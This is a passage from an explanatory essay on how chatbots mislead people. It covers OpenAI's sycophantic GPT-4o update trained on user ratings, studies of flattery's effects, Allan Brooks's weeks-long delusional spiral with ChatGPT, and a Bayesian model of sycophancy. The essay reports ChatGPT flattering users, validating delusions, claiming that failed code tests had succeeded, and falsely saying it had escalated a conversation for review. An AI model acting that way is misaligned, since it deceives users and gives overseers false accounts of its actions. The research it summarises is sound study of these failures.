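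The idea also draws attention to a gap in the court rulings. Rule 11 applies to the people who present a filing, so a sanctions hearing has little reason to examine how a company designed or advertised its tool. When a judge penalises only the lawyer, that is not a finding that the tool played no part. (Whether AI companies are liable for false statements is a separate legal question, which comes up later.)

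People without lawyers fit Elish's description best, and they make up most of the US entries. Many turn to a chatbot because they cannot get a lawyer. They may not know that a chatbot can invent cases or how to check that a case exists, and they have no colleague to ask. They can still lose their own case over invented citations. Charlotin lists a 2023 decision in which a Maine court dismissed a complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay legal costs. The plaintiff's filings had cited two invented cases and misrepresented some of the other material.

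Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, but it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, so a judge can expect less of them than of a lawyer like Schwartz. Warnings about sanctions are unlikely to help them much, because to act on a warning they would have to know that the citations might be false. A chatbot would help them more if it linked each citation to the full decision and said plainly when it could not find one.

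## A ChatGPT update trained on user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Other users had partly influenced these replies, because OpenAI had used their ratings in training.

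The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update's release. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

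### How several rewards become one

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text and then trains it on examples of good replies, written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Different signals can measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe or popular with users, so the result depends on how much weight each one carries.

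Suppose there are only two signals, accuracy and approval, and someone asks for an opinion on a flawed business plan. A correct but unwelcome reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval. An agreeable reply that skips the main flaw scores 0.5 and 0.8. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Weight on approval | Correct but unwelcome reply | Agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
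| 60% | 0.64 | 0.68 |

If *w* is the weight on approval, the correct reply scores 1 − 0.6*w* and the agreeable one 0.5 + 0.3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. Above that, training favours the agreeable reply. A completely false reply that scored 0 for accuracy and 0.8 for approval would need a weight of about 71% to beat the correct reply, so in this example a half-true reply overtakes the correct one at a lower weight than a false reply does.

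The example also shows how adding a signal can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one's weight stays the same. If accuracy and approval each start with a weight of 1, approval has half the total. Adding thumbs ratings with a weight of 0.5 that favour the same replies as the approval signal raises approval's share to 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%, and the agreeable reply now scores higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or what its main signal measured, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism.

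### Why OpenAI released it

The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, including standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company decided to launch the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' unease.

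The trial with users was a poor check on this particular change. OpenAI's listed measures for such trials include thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have not improved. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also reflect what people like.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

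This is the company's own explanation, and outsiders cannot test how much the ratings mattered by retraining GPT-4o without them. It also describes how the model behaved but does not show that anyone formed a false belief as a result.

### Which conversations users rate highly

A study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gives a better idea of what people reward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's view of reality. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) fell into the severe category, which included replies that confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information.

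That figure measures the potential to mislead. In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on the belief. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to mislead, the most common problem was that Claude endorsed what the user already believed. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. Most of these errors therefore seem to have needed both the user's belief and the model's agreement.

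The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. These users often expressed regret, commonly about sending a message Claude had drafted instead of trusting their own intuition.

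This suggests that ratings are good at detecting harm only when users notice it, because a person who has just come to believe something false has no reason to complain about it.

The study does not show that people liked these conversations because they were misleading. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, which may have been helpful in other ways, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The classifiers made mistakes, and the researchers could not follow users across conversations. Rates may differ for other chatbots.

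Instead of training on raw ratings, many companies use a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people would prefer and then supplies the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that would distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. It chose harmful replies about as often as random selection would have, so it did not reliably discourage them, though it also did not favour them as the raw ratings might suggest.

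### What agreeable replies do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 US adults each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to affirm what the person had done or to disapprove of it. Compared with people who used the disapproving version, those who used the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the replies about 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

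Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. Reading one affirming reply moved their judgments by 1.5 to 2 points. The effect was about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI, even though people trusted the supposed AI less. Labeling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

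The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of agreement, because the other chatbot disapproved of the user, which may have made people doubt themselves. The researchers didn't include a neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. It is also hard to say who was right in a private quarrel, so these results are only indirect evidence about false beliefs.

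*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with clearer answers, repairing faulty computer code. In the study, 24 undergraduates tried to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, both built on GPT-4.1. On a scale from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the performance of a fully repaired program, students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one. The result with the agreeable chatbot was not significantly better than no improvement.

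The students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally. But the agreeable chatbot tended to confirm the misconceptions, and students then spent time on irrelevant fixes. The two chatbots' accuracy did not differ significantly on questions that contained no misconception. Most of the harm therefore required both the student's mistake and the chatbot's agreement.

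Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference related to agreement, and the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. One student who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. If these students had been rating ChatGPT, their ratings would have given OpenAI little reason to prefer the less agreeable version, even though it worked better.

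The gap between an ordinary chatbot and a sycophantic one would probably be smaller in normal use. A separate model that had seen the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, which gave the corrective one help it would not normally have. The agreeable one had instructions to be sycophantic, and students had to write down their theories first, which gave it more to agree with.

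Ordinary chatbots can make people more confident too. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. The paper argues that a chatbot can mislead by choosing examples that fit the user's guess, even if each example is true. (A later section explains the mathematics.)

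### Do the raters share in the error?

The people who rated GPT-4o's replies contributed to the update as a group, but hardly at all as individuals. Removing one person's thumbs-up would almost certainly not have changed the model's behaviour, but the model might well have behaved differently if the ratings as a whole had favoured accurate replies over agreeable ones.

The raters are not responsible for how the model treated other people. Each of them reacted to a reply to their own question, often without seeing an alternative, and could not know how much weight the reaction would carry. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to kind words after a bad day is not recommending the same tone for feedback on a stranger's business plan. OpenAI extended those reactions to other conversations when it turned the ratings into a general reward. It accepts in its own account that it is "ultimately our responsibility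 to interpret that feedback correctly".

The company was partly giving people the agreeable chatbot they wanted. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority of participants chose the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. But they chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these reasons a user had, so the design of the rating button is partly to blame for what the company learns from it.

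People may also dislike the way a chatbot disagrees more than the disagreement itself. In the policy discussions described earlier, Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. Their prompts changed tone and agreement together, so they could not tell which one people were reacting to. If people were reacting mostly to tone, a company could train a model to disagree more kindly without losing much approval.

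Ratings are probably not the main source of sycophancy in every model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. After training on example replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after training on preferences between replies. This preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

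This shifts some responsibility from raters to developers, who choose the example replies. It does not contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns a new reward added to a model that was already in use. The effects of raters and example replies are also hard to separate completely. Larger models wrote many of the examples, and those models had been through preference training, so earlier raters may have influenced what they wrote.

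### What has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and try some updates first with volunteers. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. These changes address the mistakes it described, especially the decision to let popularity override the testers' concerns. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic described its latest models in December 2025 as "the least sycophantic of any to date".

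Independent tests show that sycophancy remained common in 2026. Naveed and Fain measured it in GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without their accuracy-first prompt.

| Test | No special prompt | Accuracy-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's view on questions about language technology (50% is neutral) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions without questioning them | 50.5% | 20.3% |
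| Sided with the user in both versions of a conflict, each told by a different party | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| Answered general-knowledge questions correctly | 54.3% | 53.0% |

The instruction greatly reduced some forms of sycophancy and had little effect on general knowledge. The model could therefore agree less, and its usual behaviour was largely the provider's choice.

Sycophancy varies widely between models and with the test. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often five models that handle images and text gave in to the user in their written reasoning. When the pressure came in a single message, the average rate was 17.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 37.1% for Grok 4.2 and 61.4% for Mistral Small 4. When the pressure continued over several messages, Grok's rate fell to 10.9%, the lowest of the five, while Mistral's was still 56.7%.

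None of these tests included the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, so they can't show how much has improved since April 2025. Most sycophancy tests are also short. *SPINE* (2026) puts models under pressure for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's previous reply. That is closer to a real conversation in which a user keeps returning to the same belief, although some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues found lasted more than a hundred exchanges.

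## Long conversations that build up a delusion

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's confidence in a false belief grows as the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness.

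Brooks later gave journalists his transcript, in which he had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. Accounts include DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* story, and Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*.

### How the belief grew

On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a "2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages of his first question, it was telling him that he had "pierced the veil". When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered "Not even remotely crazy". He pointed out his lack of education, and it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had none either.

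Each new claim then built on the one before. By 8 May, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that the theory was worth patenting. It wrote real programs to try the theory on encryption, and when these made little progress it reported success anyway. A theory that could break encryption would put banks and governments in danger, so ChatGPT told him to warn them. It drafted messages, which he sent to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many security experts.

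Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told Brooks that people were silent because the findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable". This gave him a reason to treat the lack of interest as support for the theory, when it was evidence against it.

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. On 13 May, he asked whether it was "stuck in some role-playing loop", and it replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT gave Brooks a list of reasons he was not having delusions of grandeur. His friends helped less than his brother did, because several of them also found the theory exciting.

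Brooks stopped believing the theory on 24 May. He had already tried Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that if the theory was viable he would be a genius. He had taken this conditional statement as support. After more experts failed to answer him, he went back to Gemini and asked, in neutral and hypothetical terms, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was "approaching 0%". Brooks spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT stated that none of it was true.

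Brooks then told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT wrote that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks doubted this, it wrote that it had manually triggered a review, and a few hours later that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

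Brooks had just learned that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks, but he still could not tell from the chat window that this claim was false. He also wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

### What Brooks, ChatGPT and the interface contributed

Brooks supplied the first speculation and kept returning to it, while sleeping badly and using cannabis. He also checked the chatbot's claims far more often than most people would, but usually by asking the same chatbot. Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, did the same when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real.

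Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. Milton reports that the tools found unwavering agreement in 86% of the messages and praise for Brooks's uniqueness in 91%. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update before Brooks asked about pi, so that version cannot explain what happened to him.

The interface contributed too. OpenAI had recently made ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations by default, so opening a new chat did not give Brooks a fresh start. ChatGPT replied in long, orderly lists, a format that the mathematician Terence Tao told the *Times* can make weak content look rigorous. A line at the bottom of every conversation stated that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it did not prevent the delusion.

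The reporters also gave excerpts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. According to the *Times* story, both responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. Yet Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks described it without including the conversation. This suggests that the accumulated conversation mattered more than which company's model replied. The comparison is imperfect, because Brooks had also worded his question more neutrally and the reporters may have used a different version of Gemini.

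### Logs from 19 people

Other users have had similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps to run. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusion or the chatbot claimed to have feelings.

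More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The chatbots often rephrased the user's idea, extended it and told the user how important it was. Moore and colleagues found that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot had claimed to be sentient or professed emotions.

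When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to express it.

The study had no comparison logs from heavy users who did not develop delusions, so nobody can tell how much of this behaviour was specific to spirals and how much was typical of these chatbots.

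### Who influenced whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used essentially the same logs, 390,447 messages from 19 people, to estimate how much users and chatbots influenced each other. A language model classified 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then built a statistical model that predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion from the messages before it. Influence can travel along four pathways:

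- **Reinforcement:** the chatbot's delusional messages make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional.
- **Mirroring:** the user's delusional messages do the same to the chatbot's.
- **Entrenchment:** the user's delusional messages affect the user's own later ones.
- **Self-consistency:** the chatbot's delusional messages affect the chatbot's own later ones.

Each delusional message influences a speaker, and that influence fades by a fixed proportion every time the speaker takes a turn. If new delusional messages arrive before the old influence has faded, the effects add up.

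Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the reinforcement pathway to test whether chatbots only echo their users. The two-way model, which included the pathway, fitted the logs significantly better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, for three extra parameters). But with about 181,000 user messages, even a weak influence would produce a significant result, so the size of the estimates matters more than the test result.

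| Pathway | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and average influence are in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A user's message has a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect fades quickly. In the model, the message's influence after *n* turns is 5.68 × e^(−1.51*n*), compared with 1.25 × e^(−0.86*n*) for the influence of a chatbot's message on the user.

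| Turns later | User's influence on chatbot | Chatbot's influence on user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 (odds × 3.51) | 0.53 (odds × 1.70) |
| 2 | 0.28 (odds × 1.32) | 0.22 (odds × 1.25) |
| 3 | 0.06 (odds × 1.06) | 0.09 (odds × 1.10) |

The chatbot's influence on the user overtakes the user's influence on the chatbot between the second and third turns, but by then both are small. A single user message still has a greater total effect on the chatbot over all later turns (1.61) than a single chatbot message has on the user (0.92). The chatbot's average influence over the logs is higher mainly because chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages (59,822 against 27,677). The uncertainty ranges for the two averages also overlap, so it is unclear from the logs which side influenced the other more.

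Three turns after a delusional message, the chatbot's influence on itself was still about 0.56, roughly six times the influence on the user at that point. This self-influence multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven in about a quarter of chatbot messages. Users' influence on themselves had an effect that large in only 2.8% of user messages.

This is plausible because a model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. It would also help explain why Brooks's doubts had so little effect. A sceptical question adds one message to a transcript that already contains hundreds of enthusiastic ones. Sycophancy may explain why a chatbot takes up a user's idea, and self-consistency may explain why it continues with the idea after the user has stopped pushing it.

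The estimate for self-consistency may be too high because the statistical model allows for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. A conversation about a delusional theory will contain many delusional replies in a row simply because it stays on the subject, and the statistical model may count some of that repetition as the chatbot influencing itself.

The data have other limits:

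- **Selection:** People donated these logs because they felt harmed. Conversations in which a user lost interest, or the chatbot talked them out of an idea, are probably under-represented.
- **Models:** Ten people mostly used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5. Nobody knows which model the other eight used.
- **Labels:** When the labelling model marked a user's message as delusional, most human raters agreed only 67% of the time. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.
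- **Cause:** The analysis shows that chatbots' messages help predict what users write next. A manic episode that was building for other reasons could produce the same pattern if the chatbot spelled out what the user was only hinting at.

An experiment could settle the last point, but it would be unethical to lead people into delusions on purpose.

### Would the delusion have arisen anyway?

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes spirals as a feedback loop between a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases. A user suggests something false, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version. In the paper's simulations, a simulated user says that colleagues left them out of a lunch, perhaps on purpose, and both the user and the chatbot become more paranoid as the conversation continues. The simulations show that such a loop is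 possible, but they are weak evidence about people because the simulated user displayed the biases that the loop requires.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes that a chatbot contributes in three ways: it copies the user's style of language, agrees too readily, and generates material that fits the user's own life and ideas. In one case from the paper, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT sycophantically agreed that the receipt needed analysis, then went beyond agreement by claiming to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. The paper calls the combination an "amplification spiral" and presents it as a hypothesis, noting that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

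(Sycophancy could have this effect even on someone who reasons perfectly, as Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show with a model that the next section explains.)

The rival view is that technology gives delusions their subject but does not cause them. People have had delusions about radio, television and satellites, and few psychiatrists would say that the radio made them ill. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) sets out this possibility in a case report on Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman. She had no history of psychosis but took prescription stimulants and had not slept for 36 hours. She asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It first told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. After she pressed it, it wrote about "digital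 resurrection tools" and told her, "You're not crazy," and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

She recovered with antipsychotic medication. The delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, resumed stimulants and lost sleep again. This time she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

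The second episode supports the rival view, since the illness came back even though the chatbot contributed much less. But comparing the two episodes isn't fair, because by the second she had already had one psychotic episode and had stopped her treatment. Pierre and colleagues do not adopt the rival view. After reading her conversations, they concluded that the chatbot had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode.

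Augustin and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so counting cases will not settle whether ChatGPT causes these illnesses.

Each view may be right about different people. For someone like Ms. A, with several risk factors, a chatbot may worsen an illness or bring it on earlier. Brooks's case is harder to explain that way, because psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence, and he gave up his belief the same day that Gemini's output contradicted it. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, while Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If the therapist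 is right, Brooks had an ordinary false belief that lasted as long as the chatbot's replies kept supporting it, but on either diagnosis he and the chatbot produced the error together.

### What might stop a spiral

Better models would help. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the donated logs and had other models write the chatbot's replies. A language model then judged whether each reply showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's belief or claiming to be conscious.

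| Model writing the replies | Rate of delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o scored 50.3% on a second attempt, so the fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%. That improvement is still large, but it was not inevitable, since the older GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4o, and making models larger or letting them reason did not reliably help.

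The excerpts had at most 20 messages, whereas Brooks and ChatGPT had more than 5,000 exchanges. Longer histories made the results worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The low figure for GPT-5.4 is therefore probably an underestimate for the conversations that matter most. The test also can't show whether a better reply would have changed the user's mind, because the user's next message is always the one they sent to the original chatbot.

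Such tests also may not show what people see in an app, because researchers usually reach models through a developer connection that bypasses the ordinary chat page. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and found large differences. On the chat page, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, but it was not always consistent. One grader quoted in the paper noted that a reply had "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence".

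OpenAI says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced improper responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%. In August 2025 it also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A break may help someone who has not slept, but the conversation is unchanged when they come back. If Mehta and colleagues are right about self-consistency, starting a new conversation with memory switched off should do more, because it removes the chatbot's own earlier replies. Brooks did something similar when he asked Gemini a neutral question.

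Companies could also try to detect spirals automatically, as Adler's use of OpenAI's tools suggests, but false alarms are a serious problem. When Moore and colleagues checked the 133 user messages that their labelling model had marked as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. Some users are writing fiction or describing religious beliefs, and Mehta and colleagues warn against using labels like theirs for automatic enforcement. When a conversation is flagged, the provider could more safely have a fresh copy of the model assess the user's claim without the conversation history. Researchers could test this on the donated logs without exposing anyone to harm.

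It is less clear what a chatbot should tell someone once it has detected the problem. Gemini's blunt answer worked for Brooks, but he had asked for it and was already having doubts. Mehta and colleagues cite psychotherapy research that found contradicting a delusion often fails, and their analysis did not cover replies that refused or corrected the user. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed something false, which tests of single replies do not measure.

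Adler's advice to give chatbots an accurate, up-to-date list of their features is easier to follow, because a company knows what its product can do and does not need to judge a user's state of mind. Such a list could have stopped ChatGPT from promising Brooks a report that it had no way to send, though it would not have stopped him from believing in his theory.

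## A model in which a rational user is misled

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether weighing the evidence more carefully would have protected someone like Allan Brooks. The simulated user weighed evidence perfectly but could still become almost certain of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

### How the model works

The conversation concerns one question with a true answer and a false one. The user starts undecided, at 50%, and each round has four steps:

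1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure of the false answer states it 70% of the time.
2. The bot sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true answer and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial bot picks at random, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the user's opinion. In the first version of the model, it may invent this evidence.
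4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that the bot replies sycophantically in a given round. A catastrophic spiral occurs when the user becomes 99% confident in the false answer within 100 rounds.

A message supporting the false answer would turn up 60% of the time if that answer were right and 40% of the time if it were wrong, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the user's odds on the false answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A message supporting the true answer divides the odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A user who starts at even odds and sees three more messages for the false answer than for the true one gives the false answer a 77% probability. With six more, the probability is 92%, and with twelve more it is 99.2%, or odds of about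 130 to 1.

An impartial bot seldom gets anyone that far, because most of its messages favour the truth. But if the bot is always sycophantic and may invent evidence, its replies depend only on what the user says. It supports whichever opinion the user happens to state early on, which makes the user more likely to state it again. The paper's settings imply that users would reach 99% confidence in one answer or the other after about 17 rounds on average, and half of them would be wrong.

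These users apply Bayes' rule correctly. Their only error is to assume that the bot is impartial.

### Misleading someone with true statements

Chandra and colleagues then stopped the bot from inventing evidence but still let it choose which of its two true pieces to report. When the user states the false answer, the bot can support it unless both pieces favour the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The bot can therefore report evidence for the false answer 64% of the time, whereas an impartial bot would do so 40% of the time.

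Selection also helps users who state the true answer. The bot then reports evidence against it only when both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. If *p* is the user's confidence in the false answer, the chance that an always-sycophantic bot's next message favours that answer is:

0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*

For an undecided user this is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. It passes 50% when *p* is about 71%, and above that level the user's belief tends to drift towards the falsehood. Three net messages are enough to take an undecided user past it.

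The 71% tipping point and the others below are calculated from the paper's settings. They apply to a user who does not suspect sycophancy.

| Sycophancy rate | Tipping point if the bot may invent evidence | Tipping point if the bot is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 53% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 25% | 80% | None |
| 10% | None | None |

The same settings imply that about half of unsuspecting users would spiral with an always-sycophantic bot that may invent evidence, about 15% with an always-sycophantic bot that is truthful, and under 1% with an impartial bot. In the simulations, even a truthful bot with a sycophancy rate of 10% caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. At that rate, the messages support the truth on average, however confident the user is, so a spiral requires a chance run of misleading messages, which the bot's selection of evidence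 makes more likely.

A real chatbot may have many more than two pieces of evidence to choose from. If it has ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of favouring the truth, the chance that at least one favours the falsehood is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A chatbot that searches the web could often find something true that supports a false belief, even when the evidence as a whole is strongly against it.

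### Warning the user

In the next version of the model, the user is warned that the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often, and at first treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each reply then changes the user's beliefs about both the question and the bot.

| | Unsuspecting user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| **Bot may invent evidence** | Most spirals, rising to about half of users at a rate of 100% | Far fewer, but significantly more than with an impartial bot at rates of 10% to 50%; the number falls from 60% upwards |
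| **Bot is truthful** | Fewer than with invention, but significantly more than with an impartial bot even at 10% | Fewer than for unsuspecting users, but significantly more than with an impartial bot from 20% upwards |

If a bot may invent evidence, warned users do worse when it is sometimes sycophantic than when it always is. An undecided user's stated opinions switch back and forth. A fully sycophantic bot agrees every time, while an impartial one would agree about half the time. Each agreement therefore doubles the odds that the bot is fully sycophantic rather than impartial, and ten in a row multiply them by 1,024, so the user soon learns to ignore the fully sycophantic bot.

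A bot that is sycophantic half the time agrees with an undecided user in about 75% of rounds. A single disagreement proves that it is not always sycophantic, so the user has reason to give its replies some weight. Suppose the user states the false answer and the bot supports it. A user who knew that the sycophancy rate was 50% would multiply the odds of the false answer by only 1.14, but one who thought the rate was 20% would multiply them by 1.31, which is too much.

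Sycophancy is harder to detect when a bot uses only true evidence. Even if such a bot is always sycophantic, it sometimes has no evidence that supports the user, so it agrees with an undecided user about 74% of the time. That rate is almost the same as for a bot that invents evidence half the time, so it is hard to tell the two apart by agreement alone. In the simulations, the truthful bot misled warned users more than the inventing bot did.

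Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents evidence regardless of the user's opinion. It generally misled warned users less than the sycophantic bot that invents evidence, which suggests that sycophancy does harm beyond the false statements. The exception was at rates of 80% or more, where random inventions were harder to detect than ones that always matched the user's opinion.

### The limits of persuading a rational person

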